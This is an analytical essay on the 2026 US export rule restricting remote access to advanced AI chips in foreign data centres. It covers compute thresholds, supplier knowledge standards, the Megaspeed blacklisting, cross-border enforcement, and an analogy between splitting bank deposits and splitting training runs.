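The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) adds section 744.24 to the export regulations. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced AI chips, or servers containing them, to a foreign data centre if they know that it provides, or will provide, access to more than 12,000,000 "aggregate TPP" (total processing performance) to or for a covered company. BIS decides applications case by case, and the usual licence exceptions do not apply.

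The rule covers a company if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in Macau or an arms-embargoed country. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) lists 24 such countries, including China, Russia and Iran. The rule therefore covers the German subsidiary of a Shanghai company but not a German company with a branch in Shanghai.

The words "to or for" extend the rule to customers' customers. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026), the rule's preamble applies it to a data centre whose customer comes from an unrestricted country but trains or helps to train models for a covered company, or provides models to it. Suppose a French developer rents 1,000 H100s in Norway and sells access to its model to a Chinese retailer. Under the preamble, the Norwegian data centre could need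 a licence because of a company it has never dealt with. A court might well read "for" more narrowly.

The rule adds up a customer's access across "linked data centers", which share resources, balance workloads and replicate data "as a unified whole". An operator therefore cannot stay below the threshold by dividing the customer's chips between them. This test is better than the minimum network speed in BIS's 2024 reporting proposal because it depends on how the operator uses the sites.

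The rule is less clear about whether an operator must add together the compute it rents to separate customers. If two unrelated Chinese companies each rent 400 H100s in the same building, each has access to about 6.3 million TPP, but together they have 12.7 million. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer consider the question unresolved. The plural "companies" in the threshold suggests that the operator must add them together, whereas Katten advise operators to track compute for each customer group. BIS should settle this in the final rule, since an operator in this position currently cannot tell whether it needs a licence.

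### About 758 H100s

A chip's total processing performance (TPP) is its peak speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Aggregate TPP is the sum over all the chips in a group. An H100's TPP is 15,832 in both 16-bit and 8-bit format, because the chip runs 8-bit operations twice as fast. The owner of a group of H100s therefore does not face the uncertainty about number formats that made BIS's proposed reporting threshold hard to apply.

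National Law Review converts the threshold into hardware:

| Hardware | TPP per unit | Units needed to exceed 12,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
| NVIDIA B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| NVIDIA B300 | 54,000 | 223 |
| GB200 rack with 72 B200s | 2,592,000 | 5 |

At 40% of their peak speed, 758 H100s complete about 2.6×10^22 operations a day. They would need about a year to reach 10^25 operations, the EU's threshold for systemic risk, and more than ten years to reach the 10^26 in the American state laws. They would draw about one megawatt, while the figures in the two data centre bills before Congress are 20 and 50 megawatts. On the 16-bit reading, BIS's 2024 proposal would have required reporting for clusters of about 101,000 H100s or more, roughly 133 times as many.

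BIS never enforced the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 and has now formally rescinded it. The rule would have let each customer receive 26,900,000 TPP a year without a licence. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) calls the new threshold "notably low" in comparison.

Such a low threshold makes a violation easier to prove. A large training run would exceed it by so much that the parties could hardly claim to have miscounted. BIS needs to show how many chips the customer could use, who owns the customer and what the supplier or operator knew. Bills and contracts contain most of the evidence on the number of chips. As with a duty to report clusters, the government doesn't have to prove what anyone used the chips for.

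The rule also covers many harmless cases. A company could rent 758 H100s to run a customer-service chatbot, which would cost about $18,000 a day at $1 per chip-hour. BIS cannot inspect every data centre of that size, so it depends on suppliers to do most of the checking. This is workable for chips because few companies make them, but less so once the chips have passed through several resellers.

The threshold also measures capacity at a given moment rather than total use. A customer that rents 800 H100s for an afternoon exceeds it, but one that rents 750 for three years does not, despite performing vastly more operations. A customer could also rent below the threshold from each of several unconnected operators. Scattered chips are much less useful for a single training run, but they can run copies of a finished model well.

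### When the customer changes and the chips stay put

Suppose a Norwegian data centre legally imports 2,000 H100s for local customers and two years later rents 800 of them to a Chinese company. Although the chips haven't moved or changed owner, BIS treats the change from a permitted use to a prohibited one as a "transfer (in-country)", which requires a licence. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the duty to obtain one falls on whoever possesses the chips, even if that company had no part in importing them.

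Without this provision, an operator could have imported chips for one customer and rented them to another the next day. But the provision is much harder to enforce than a rule on shipping. In the Super Micro case, defendants allegedly filled a warehouse with dummy servers because the real ones were missing. An inspector at the Norwegian site, by contrast, would find every server in place with the right serial number. The only evidence of a violation would be in the operator's contracts, payments and usage records, most of which are outside the United States.

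A data centre that already provided a "significant volume" of computing power to covered companies must obtain a licence within 90 days if it wants to continue. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer calculate the deadline as 17 February 2027 and point out that applying by then is not enough, so an operator could miss the deadline if BIS is slow. The rule does not define "significant volume", although BIS probably means the 12,000,000 threshold.

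An operator that misses the deadline may "face future export restrictions". This threatens a company that plans to buy the next generation of chips far more than one that already has all the chips it wants. WilmerHale notes that the rule does not identify which existing prohibition these licences would lift, which would complicate a prosecution for missing the deadline.

BIS has also given operators a reason not to apply for a licence. It now claims that the 2023 requirement already covered chips sent to a data centre where a covered company used more than 50% of the total compute. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) quotes BIS's advice that companies in violation "should submit a voluntary self disclosure". An operator whose main customer since 2024 has been Chinese would therefore give BIS evidence against itself by applying. Katten recommends talking to a lawyer before disclosing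 anything. If BIS wants to know about all existing arrangements, it should promise not to penalise operators for past conduct that they report before the deadline.

### The exclusion for recommender systems

The licence requirement does not apply if a covered company uses the computing power only for a "commercial recommender system". According to WilmerHale, such a system must have no purpose or use other than sorting or recommending commercial products, services or content. A system that ranks shoes for an online shop's customers qualifies, but one that generates new text, images or software does not. BIS exempts recommenders because, in its view, they do not pose the same threat to national security.

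A supplier that relies on the exclusion must report the customer, the aggregate TPP and the checks it performed. This gives BIS a list of large remote users that it would otherwise lack, although the list includes only those that claim to be harmless. A customer can switch the same chips from ranking products to training a language model within a day, so the report's accuracy depends on how well the supplier knows what its customer is doing.

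Katten found that the rule's preamble contradicts the regulation. The preamble suggests that operators serving recommender systems may continue for 90 days and then need a licence, but the regulation exempts them. The regulation should prevail, but a careful operator would ask BIS first.

### What a supplier has to know

A supplier needs a licence only if it has "knowledge" of the prohibited use. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) explains that export regulations define this to include awareness of a high probability that something is true or will happen. A supplier who never asked about the use could therefore still need a licence.

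This standard lies between actual knowledge and recklessness. If a new Norwegian company orders servers, the payment comes from Shanghai and the named technical contacts are Chinese engineers, the server maker is probably aware of a high probability that a Chinese company will use the servers. If only one customer in ten at a large data centre is Chinese, a supplier that ignores the possibility may be reckless, but the probability would be hard to call high.

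The new rule narrows this gap because suppliers are now expected to obtain information about the data centre's own know-your-customer checks and be able to give it to BIS. The checks must cover whether people or companies in Macau or an embargoed country directly or indirectly own or control any customer. This goes further than the headquarters test. National Law Review reports that BIS wanted to stop companies from escaping the rule through restructurings or spin-offs.

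A supplier that ships without a licence must also tell the recipient that a later change to a restricted use will need BIS's authorisation, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Katten adds that this notice must be in writing. An operator that has received it can hardly claim ignorance if it later rents the chips to a covered company. A prosecutor could use the notice much as prosecutors in Houston could use Alan Hao Hsu's written acknowledgement that certain products needed an export licence. BIS can also notify individual companies in writing that specified items need a licence, which would make it even harder for those companies to claim ignorance.

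### How silence becomes costly

If a data centre will not or cannot provide enough information, the rule treats this as a red flag that "presumptively provides you with 'knowledge'". The supplier can rebut the presumption by resolving the red flag before shipping.

A server maker asked to sell 1,000 H100s to a data centre that will not identify its customers can find out who they are in some other way, apply for a licence or decline the sale. If it ships anyway and a Chinese company turns out to be renting all the chips, BIS can presume that the server maker knew. At $25,000 a chip, the shipment is worth $25 million, and export law allows a civil penalty of up to twice that.

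The data centre does not commit an offence under this provision by refusing to answer, and it may have an innocent reason, such as a confidentiality clause. But a supplier that faces a $50 million penalty will probably refuse to sell it the chips. If the supplier sells anyway and the data centre's customers all turn out to be Norwegian banks, BIS would have little reason to pursue the supplier, because the prohibited use it supposedly knew about never existed.

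The presumption matters most in civil cases. Civil export penalties often require no proof of intent or knowledge, but here the duty to get a licence depends on knowledge, so BIS has to establish knowledge even to impose a fine. In a criminal trial the prosecutor must also prove wilfulness, and American courts do not let a mandatory presumption replace proof of the defendant's state of mind. A supplier that sent chips to a data centre whose operator did not answer questions might therefore be fined, but a conviction would require more evidence, such as an email in which a sales manager told colleagues to stop asking questions.

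This is a promising way to enforce a duty on people officials cannot easily question. But it works only if the data centre wants to buy more chips from suppliers that obey American law. An operator that has all the chips it needs, or buys them from smugglers, loses nothing by staying silent. A customer that gives a false name also has no licensing duty of its own, although BIS could put it on the Entity List, a blacklist of foreign companies.

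### Did BIS have the power to do this?

BIS had told the industry for years that it did not regulate the renting out of computing power. The law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) traces this position to an advisory opinion of January 2009, which BIS reaffirmed in 2014. BIS reasoned that a company providing computational capacity did not ship or transmit "any commodity, software, or technology to the user" (quoted by WilmerHale).

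BIS also supported the Remote Access Security Act, which would have let it restrict foreign adversaries' access to chips through cloud services. The bill would have expanded the Export Control Reform Act, the 2018 statute behind BIS's export rules. It attracted support from both parties but did not become law. WilmerHale argues that BIS apparently supported the bill because it thought it needed a new statute, which makes its decision to act without one notable. BIS's support doesn't prove that it lacked the power, because agencies sometimes ask Congress to confirm a power they believe they already have.

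The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) answers that the new control is "a logical extension of existing controls". Sending chips to a covered company already required a licence, and the rule stops that company from renting the same computing power instead. The press release *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says the rule aims to stop companies from circumventing existing restrictions through data centres in third countries. It also attributes the drafting to the Treasury and the National Security Council. WilmerHale see this as a sign of a split within the government over whether to issue the rule at all.

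This answer is strong when a supplier ships chips to a data centre, because hardware crosses a border and BIS has long restricted exports according to how the buyer will use them. It is weaker when an operator only changes customers, because regulating that change comes closest to regulating a service. But export regulations already define an in-country transfer as a change in an item's end use or end user within the same foreign country, so BIS can argue that it is applying that definition to the chips and not regulating the service.

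BIS now says that the 2023 requirement "is not, and has never been" limited to chips sent to covered companies as recipients or end users, and that the phrase "for an entity" always included a data centre's main remote customer. The claim about the past is the hardest to defend, and Morrison Foerster call BIS's assertions about earlier deployments "contestable". A company that read the 2009 opinion, its 2014 confirmation and the narrower warning of May 2025 would reasonably have concluded that it could rent out its chips. It would be very difficult to prove that such a company wilfully broke the law in 2024.

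No court had ruled on any of this by the end of November 2026. The Export Control Reform Act exempts BIS's rules from much of the ordinary procedure for challenging regulations in court, so a court test is more likely to come from a company that BIS penalises, and that may take years. Until then, most large suppliers will probably comply, because they depend on BIS for other licences.

### Data centres inside the United States

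This rule doesn't cover chips in American data centres, so a Chinese company may trigger the licence requirement by renting 758 H100s in Norway but not by renting 100,000 in Ohio. Those in Ohio have not been exported, and the regulations define an in-country transfer as something that happens in a foreign country, as National Law Review points out.

American officials have more power over operators in the United States than over those abroad, but they need to know which operator to ask. A customer that wanted to hide a large training run from the American government could still rent chips inside the United States under another company's name, and this rule would not require the operator to find out who the real customer was.

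The rule does require some regular reporting, but again only for chips abroad. Exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence because BIS considers the risk of diversion there too high. Recipients headquartered in the US are exempt if the supplier reports each month who received the chips, where they went, how many were sent and their total processing performance (TPP). BIS will therefore collect better records of American companies' new chips in these five countries than of their chips in the US.

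### Earlier plans for customer checks

Two earlier proposals would have made American cloud companies identify their customers. Janet Egan and Lennart Heim's 2023 paper, *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, proposed identity checks like those that banks perform. Providers would keep records on customers who used more than a set amount of compute and report high-risk ones to the government, which would adjust the threshold as technology changed. Egan and Heim argued that controlling access is more precise than controlling sales, because a provider can limit how much compute a customer gets and cut it off at any time, which nobody can do once a chip has reached its buyer.

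The Commerce Department's proposed rule of January 2024 adopted part of this idea. American cloud companies would have had to verify the identity of foreign customers, make their foreign resellers do the same, and report foreign customers who trained large models that could help with cyberattacks. The rule would have applied to the Chinese customer in Ohio, but it did not cover domestic customers, so it would not have affected an American company hiding a training run.

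Commerce had not finished the rule when Trump revoked Biden's AI order, which was the basis for requiring reports of large AI training runs. But Commerce kept its power to require identity checks on foreign cloud customers, which came from an order Trump issued at the end of his first term to combat cyberattacks.

Customer checks then returned in export rules. A January 2026 rule in the Federal Register made "rigorous" customer checks by recipients, to prevent unauthorised remote access, a condition of licences for chip exports to China. The November rule extended the idea to foreign data centres generally. Unlike in the scheme Egan and Heim proposed, suppliers and data centres keep most of the information themselves, and BIS sees it only if it asks, receives a licence application or gets a report under one of the exclusions. Under the 2024 proposal, officials would have been told about a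 foreign customer's large training run on an American company's chips without having to suspect anyone first.

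## Megaspeed, Malaysia and the reach of law across borders

BIS blacklisted Megaspeed International, a Singapore-based cloud company that rents out Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia, on 23 November 2026, four days after the agency's remote-access rule took effect. American officials suspect the company of helping to divert AI chips to China. Megaspeed denies this, and no charges against it were publicly known by the end of November. Authorities in the United States, Singapore and Malaysia have looked into the company, and both Asian governments say they lack information that Washington could give them.

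### The investigation

Megaspeed was once part of 7Road, a Chinese games company, according to Eastland and Diaz in *US blacklists Megaspeed, firm at centre of Nvidia chip-smuggling probe*. Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed and its affiliates imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware between 2023 and November 2025, a figure repeated in Head Topics' *Megaspeed Blacklisted by US for Nvidia Chip Diversion Suspicions*. That sum would buy about 131,000 H100s at the price in the Earthmade smuggling case, which was $281,000 for a server with eight chips. A single cluster of that size could complete a 10^26-operation training run in about three weeks. But Megaspeed has affiliates in several countries, so it probably never connected all its chips.

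The Legal 500's *The Megaspeed Investigation* (2026) summarises a timeline of the inquiry that the Commerce and Justice Departments published on 16 November. Commerce opened the inquiry in 2024 after its monitoring detected suspicious activity. In May 2025 investigators asked Nvidia for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. In June BIS agents and Singaporean officers visited the company and interviewed its chief executive. Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list the same month. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation. The departments announced no charges and did not identify the goods or regulations at issue, but noted that prosecutors had charged 17 people in six other chip-smuggling investigations.

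Singapore began its own inquiry into possible false declarations about server purchases in February 2025. Its police did not find enough evidence that the chief executive had lied about the purchases, according to *美商務部聯手司法部查Megaspeed 澄清調查遭拖延傳聞*, a report by the Hong Kong news site HK01. But they concluded that she had deliberately given false information to play down her role in the company, and issued a stern warning. She left Megaspeed in August 2025, and Singapore is still investigating the company and six other people.

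The blacklist also names Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singaporean subsidiary of the Chinese technology group Alibaba. An unnamed source quoted in CNA's *US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary and Megaspeed over Nvidia scandal* said Apex had paid Megaspeed and other companies about $4.2 billion in advance. The money was for renting computing capacity in Southeast Asia, and Apex took a claim on some of the companies' assets as security. The source called such arrangements common. Alibaba says Apex "has never diverted" restricted chips and that it will seek all legal avenues to protect its rights. Megaspeed says its business is lawful and complies with US export controls.

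A large prepayment is weak evidence of smuggling. If the chips stayed in Malaysia and Alibaba used them remotely, that was apparently legal before the November rule, though BIS now disputes this in some cases. If someone moved the chips to China without a licence, the case would resemble the Super Micro prosecution. The public evidence on Apex concerns payments for rented capacity and does not trace any chips to China.

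### What a blacklisting does

The Entity List names foreign companies and people that need special permission to receive American goods. The Straits Times' *Three Malaysia-based entities among seven in S-E Asia on US trade blacklist* reports that suppliers need a licence to send the seven listed companies anything covered by US export rules, and that BIS will generally refuse one. The restriction also applies to re-exporting goods already abroad to a listed company, or transferring them to it within the same country. A supplier that wilfully ships without a licence commits a crime. The listed company pays no fine and keeps the chips it already has.

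Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, doubted that the listing would even stop Megaspeed from buying new chips. BIS had left out a footnote it often uses to extend a listing to foreign-made products, and a Taiwanese company makes most of Nvidia's chips. BIS replied that a separate rule already covers advanced AI chips worldwide. Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* finds BIS's reading convincing, but notes that Megaspeed might still be able to buy some slower foreign-made chips and networking equipment.

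The more worrying gap is that a listing may not cover companies set up after it. Wiley Rein's *Commerce Expands EAR End-User Controls With New "50 Percent Rule"* (2025) explains that BIS traditionally did not apply a listing to a company's legally separate subsidiaries. In September 2025 BIS extended listings to any foreign company at least half owned by listed ones, but it suspended that rule six weeks later, in *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2025). The suspension was due to end on 9 November 2026, but BIS has apparently extended it to January 2027. The gap may be why BIS named six related companies alongside Megaspeed, though a subsidiary that Megaspeed set up the following week would not have been on the list.

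### Risk is easier to show than guilt

To list a company, officials need "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts", that it has acted against American security or foreign policy interests or poses a significant risk of doing so, according to the Federal Register. BIS relied on the second ground, risk, for all seven companies, so it has not found that Megaspeed diverted any chips. Under a 2008 rule (published on govinfo), the activities that raise concern need not involve goods covered by American export rules.

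Suppose a company has bought 5,000 H100s, inspectors can find only 3,000, and its director has lied about who owns the company. Those facts would probably justify a listing. To convict the director of illegal exporting, a prosecutor would have to prove beyond reasonable doubt that the missing chips left without a licence and that the director was responsible and knew this was illegal. The lie might support a separate charge, but it would not show where the chips went.

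The government can also list a company without publicly disclosing secret intelligence or bringing a defendant to court, which is useful when the suspects live abroad. A listing restricts future purchases rather than punishing past ones, as a conviction does. It is also much easier to impose than to remove, because the committee of officials that runs the list adds companies by majority vote but must be unanimous to take one off.

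Governments can therefore list a company quickly, but the United States did not do so with Megaspeed. BIS listed it 17 months after inspecting it, when Nvidia had already stopped selling to it. CNA notes that Commerce had added nobody to the list since October 2025, and that the administration had held off listing more than 100 other companies to avoid escalating tensions with Beijing. Senator Pete Ricketts, a Republican, proposed forcing Commerce to decide on Megaspeed within 30 days. A deadline would help, but a listing does not penalize concealment, and officials who want to punish the people responsible still have to prove what those people did.

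### Malaysia's missing records

Speedmatrix, Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, had assets worth about $2.1 billion at the end of 2024. Malaysia requires no licence to import AI chips, and its data centres do not have to disclose their customers, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia working with Singapore, US against chip smuggling*. People in the industry estimate that about half of the country's 1.4 gigawatts of data centre capacity serves the Chinese market. Nvidia goes further than Malaysian law by requiring its cloud partners to provide some customer information and limit Chinese business to 49% of their services.

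On 1 December 2026 Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told Parliament, "We do not even know who is importing these chips." The Straits Times' *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia chip buyer list to enforce curbs* reports that he had asked the United States for a list of buyers so that customs officials could check whether the equipment later left the country.

The lack of records helps to explain Malaysia's uncertain response to the Megaspeed allegations. On 10 November Johari said that Speedmatrix was not under investigation, because Malaysia had received no credible evidence or formal foreign request. Three days later his ministry said that it had not cleared the company. By 18 November Malaysia was investigating, according to CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules*. Johari wanted to see shipping manifests before accusing anyone, but a smuggler is unlikely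 to declare AI chips on a manifest. Comparing the number of chips imported with the number still in the data centres would be more useful, but officials cannot do this without import records.

### The permit rule dates from 2025

Malaysia regulates AI chips leaving the country under Directive No. 1/2025, which took effect on 14 July 2025. The Star's *Malaysia tightens export controls on US-origin AI chips* (2025) reported the rule that day. The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026) cites the digital minister for a start date of July 2026. The later date may come from Malaysia's notification of the rule to the World Trade Organization on 17 July 2026.

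The trade ministry announced that all exports, transhipment and transit of high-performance American AI chips would need a permit, but the law seems narrower. *Malaysia implements export control measures on advanced AI chips* (2025), an analysis by the Malaysian law firm Rahmat Lim & Partners, points out that exporters must give 30 days' notice only if they know or have reason to suspect that the chips may support weapons of mass destruction. An exporter sending chips to a Chinese chatbot company could argue that no notice was necessary. If the ministry wants a permit for every shipment, it should change the text of the law.

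An individual exporter who knowingly breaks the rule faces up to ten years in prison and a fine of 10 million ringgit, while one who breaks it unknowingly faces half of each. The maximum fine for a company is 20 million ringgit, or about $4.9 million, enough to buy fewer than 200 H100s. Five years in prison is severe for an unknowing breach, although someone with no reason for suspicion has no duty to give notice.

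### What the new laws would reveal

Johari announced on 12 November that Malaysia would legally require data centres to report their electricity consumption and how many AI chips they import. At roughly 700 H100s per megawatt, an operator that declares 2,000 chips needs about three megawatts to run them. If its site draws 30 megawatts, officials have a reason to ask what else is running there, though it may be ordinary cloud servers.

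The requirement would cover only chips subject to US export controls. A data centre with 20,000 chips outside those controls would not have to declare them, however large a model it could train. This limit makes sense if Malaysia mainly wants to keep its access to American chips, but it makes the requirement a poor basis for a general register of large clusters.

The separate Digital Infrastructure (Data Centre) Bill, which the Digital Ministry is drafting, should reach Parliament in 2027 if the government approves it. Either law will be harder to apply because many operators have promised their customers confidentiality. Royce Tan, an analyst at MBSB Research, points out that colocation companies, which provide the building and power for other people's machines, may not know who ultimately uses those machines. A statutory duty can override a confidentiality clause, but a colocation company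 can't report what it doesn't know, so the customer that controls the chips needs a reporting duty too.

Malaysia has also promised to tell data centres not to host or serve the blacklisted companies. This could hurt Megaspeed more than the American listing does, because it affects chips the company already owns. Malaysian officials first have to agree with BIS on which companies are Malaysian. According to The Straits Times' *Malaysia talks with US on AI chip curbs, tightens controls*, the United States counts three and Malaysia only two. One of the three is PT Megaspeed International, and "PT" is the usual prefix for an Indonesian company.

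### When a state can punish conduct abroad

A developer in country A could secretly train a model on 20,000 H100s in country B that belong to a holding company in country C. The run would reach 10^26 operations in about five months. A's parliament can pass a law that covers this conduct, but A's police cannot enter the data centre without B's consent. The law also has to make clear that it applies abroad. American courts, for example, presume that a statute applies only within the United States unless Congress clearly indicated otherwise.

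Territory is the least controversial basis for such a law. B can punish the operator for hiding a cluster on its soil if B's law imposes a reporting duty. A may also have a territorial claim, because many states prosecute offences committed partly within their borders, and the developer's engineers are directing the run from A. If A made it an offence to direct an unreported training run from its territory, wherever the chips were, it could charge those engineers' managers without claiming authority over B's data centre.

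States can also regulate their own nationals abroad, including companies formed under their law. A could require the developer to report any cluster it uses, anywhere. C could require the same of the holding company, but may have little interest in a company that has only a mailing address there. The usual gap in nationality-based jurisdiction is subsidiaries, because a subsidiary formed in B is legally a company of B. BIS's 2024 reporting proposal had this gap. A can close it by requiring the parent company to report clusters its subsidiaries control.

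Under the effects doctrine, a state applies its law to foreign conduct that causes substantial harm at home. American and European authorities have long used versions of this argument against foreign price-fixing cartels. A would have a good claim if the developer had moved abroad and someone then used its model to attack hospitals in A. Before an attack, when a report would be most useful, A could point only to a risk, which a court might consider too remote.

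If the chips came from A, export law offers another way to reach the owner in C. The United States claims continuing authority over American chips after they leave the country, and its remote-access rule relies on this claim. A could claim the same authority and make reporting the cluster a condition of the export licence. Other governments may object to such control over goods already sold. It also doesn't help against a cluster built from chips made without A's technology.

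Finally, A can restrict access to its market. The EU's AI Act applies to foreign developers that place their models on the EU market, and the Entity List keeps foreign companies from buying American goods. A can also pressure B's government. Commerce has said it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion and might respond with import restrictions, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

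Malaysia shows how effective market pressure can be. Its ministers told data centres to comply with the American rule before Washington had answered their questions about it. CIMB, a Malaysian bank, estimated that the restrictions could cut Malaysia's 2027 economic growth by 0.19 percentage points in the worst case. But a developer that already has its chips and never sells its model has much less to lose than a country that wants to keep attracting data centres.

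### Getting the defendant into court

Suppose A charges the director of the holding company in C. Extradition, the formal surrender of a suspect to another country, usually requires a treaty and "dual criminality", which means the conduct must be a crime in both countries, though not necessarily under the same name. If C has no law against hiding clusters, its courts would probably refuse to extradite someone merely for failing to report one.

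American prosecutors overcame a similar problem when they tried to extradite Meng Wanzhou, the finance chief of the Chinese technology company Huawei, from Canada. They accused her of misleading a bank about Huawei's business in Iran. Canada did not have the same sanctions on Iran, but in May 2020 a Canadian judge held that the alleged conduct was fraud, a crime in both countries. Meng returned to China in 2021 after a deal with American prosecutors, before the Canadian court had decided whether to extradite her. In A's case, a lie to the chip supplier or the landlord might also count as fraud in both countries, but A would have no fraud to charge if the director told nobody.

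Modern American extradition treaties typically cover only offences punishable by more than a year in prison in both countries. The Defense Production Act's maximum for withholding a report is exactly one year, so that offence would fall just short. Breaching the EU and state AI laws brings fines but is not a crime, so it cannot support extradition. Many countries, including China, also don't extradite their own citizens. And A can't easily collect a fine from a company whose assets are all in C, because courts generally refuse to enforce another country's penalties.

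### Getting the evidence

A also needs evidence from B, which it can formally seek through a request for mutual legal assistance. These requests pass between government ministries and often take many months. Some treaties let the receiving country refuse to search premises if the conduct is not a crime there. The training run in this example takes five months, so it could finish before A's investigators receive any documents.

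Investigators can get evidence much more quickly at home. Commerce could ask Nvidia for its sales records without any foreign government's help. The CLOUD Act of 2018 also lets investigators demand data that communications and cloud companies under American jurisdiction store abroad. However, they need the host country's cooperation to inspect a site there. According to Head Topics' *US Tightens AI Chip Exports to Singapore and Malaysia*, Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, has offered to facilitate more American checks but says that Singapore does not enforce other countries' export controls.

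Voluntary cooperation has not been enough in the Megaspeed case. Singapore says it received only "limited" help with its own inquiry despite repeated requests to the FBI and the Justice Department. Malaysia's prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim, said in mid-November that neither Singapore nor the United States had made a formal request. American officials may have had good reasons to protect a criminal investigation, but they could have told Malaysia how many chips were shipped to each buyer without revealing whom they suspected.

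C might also have a blocking law, which forbids people to obey certain foreign laws or give evidence to foreign authorities. The EU's 1996 blocking statute forbids European companies to comply with specified American sanctions on Cuba and Iran, but does not cover chip controls. China's laws are broader. Its commerce ministry can prohibit compliance with foreign measures it considers unjustified, and companies need official approval before giving foreign police or courts data stored in China.

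If C had similar laws, the director could break them by answering A's questions and break A's law by refusing. That conflict does not automatically excuse a refusal in an American court. The Supreme Court held in 1987 that a French blocking statute did not stop American courts from ordering a party to produce evidence, but that judges should consider the foreign country's interests. A could avoid some of these conflicts by requiring suppliers to get the owner's consent to inspections and the release of usage records before shipping any chips. If C's law barred the owner from consenting, the supplier would have to refuse the sale.

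## Splitting bank deposits and splitting training runs

A developer that divides a large training run into smaller ones may escape a reporting duty without moving anything abroad. American banking law has dealt with a similar problem since 1986. Banks must report cash transactions above $10,000 to the Treasury, and a customer who splits a transaction to avoid the report commits a crime called structuring.

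### The bank's duty and the customer's crime

Bank reports of large cash transactions date from the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970 and help officials find laundered money and unpaid tax. According to the eCFR's *Aggregation*, a bank must treat several cash transactions as one if it knows that they are by or on behalf of the same person and total more than $10,000 in one business day. Transactions at all its branches in the country count together. If a customer deposits $6,000 at one branch in the morning and $5,000 at another in the afternoon, a bank that knows about both must file a report. If the customer deposits $9,900 on Monday and $9,900 on Wednesday, the bank doesn't have to file one.

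The structuring offence covers deposits that this daily total misses. The U.S. Code's *Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited* makes it a crime to split a transaction "for the purpose of evading" the bank's reporting duty, to cause the bank not to file, or to cause it to file a report with a material falsehood or omission. Attempts are also crimes, as is helping someone else to structure. The regulatory definition, quoted in the federal bank regulators' guidance (FFIEC's *Appendix G*), covers any amount of cash, at any number of banks, on any number of days. The Monday-and-Wednesday customer may therefore be guilty even though the bank had no report to make, as the Treasury's financial crime bureau, FinCEN, confirms. But two such deposits alone don't prove structuring, and FFIEC tells banks to look at the customer's history before drawing that conclusion.

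Structuring carries up to five years in prison. The maximum rises to ten years and the fine doubles if the customer is also breaking another federal law or the structuring is part of a pattern of illegal activity involving more than $100,000 in a year. Wilfully withholding a report under the Defense Production Act carries at most one year, so a shopkeeper who splits $15,000 of takings risks a longer sentence than a manager who withholds a report on a $2.5 billion cluster.

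Splitting deposits to avoid a bank report is an offence even if the money is lawful, because officials need the report to find out whether it is. The same reasoning applies to compute, because an authority wants to hear about a large training run before anyone knows whether the model will be dangerous.

### Ratzlaf's cashier's cheques

In October 1988 Waldemar Ratzlaf lost $160,000 at blackjack in a Nevada casino. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Ratzlaf v. United States* (1994) describes how he returned a week later with $100,000 in cash and learned that the casino would have to report any cash payment above $10,000. It could accept a cashier's cheque without a report, so it lent him a limousine and an employee to take him to local banks. The banks also had to report large cash transactions, so Ratzlaf bought a cheque for less than $10,000 at each of several banks. Although the government never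 claimed that his cash came from crime, a jury convicted him of structuring, and the judge fined him and sentenced him to prison.

The statute at the time punished only people who broke it "willfully". Ratzlaf admitted that he knew about the banks' duty and meant to get around it, but argued that he had not known this was illegal. The U.S. Supreme Court held, by five votes to four, that the prosecution had to prove he knew it was illegal. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg wrote that structuring is "not inevitably nefarious". She imagined a business owner who deposits $9,500 twice a week for fear that larger deposits will bring a tax audit, and people who split deposits because they fear burglars or want to hide their wealth from a former spouse.

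Justice Harry Blackmun replied for the dissenters that someone who knows about a reporting duty and deliberately defeats it can hardly complain of being caught by surprise. He also explained that the problem affects customers more than banks, because a bank that fails to file a report it knows is required also knows that it is breaking the law, while a customer can know about the bank's duty without knowing that the law forbids customers to evade it.

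The same distinction applies to compute. If the law requires developers to report their own training runs, a developer is in the bank's position, and proof that it knew about the duty is most of what is needed to prove wilfulness. If compute providers must report their customers instead, a customer that splits its rentals is in Ratzlaf's position and can more plausibly claim it didn't know that splitting was illegal.

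The U.S. Department of Justice's *2033. Structuring*, an archived guide for prosecutors, reports that many pending cases had to end after the ruling because investigators had not collected evidence that defendants knew the law. The ruling also applied retroactively, so people already convicted began to challenge their convictions. Congress removed the wilfulness requirement from the offence in September 1994, eight months after the decision. Since then, prosecutors have had to prove only that the defendant acted for the purpose of evading the report.

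The Treasury could have reduced the problem earlier by having banks tell cash customers about the ban on structuring. It proposed this in 1988 but withdrew the proposal the next year. A line in the rental contract could give compute customers a similar warning about splitting training runs.

### Seizures from small businesses

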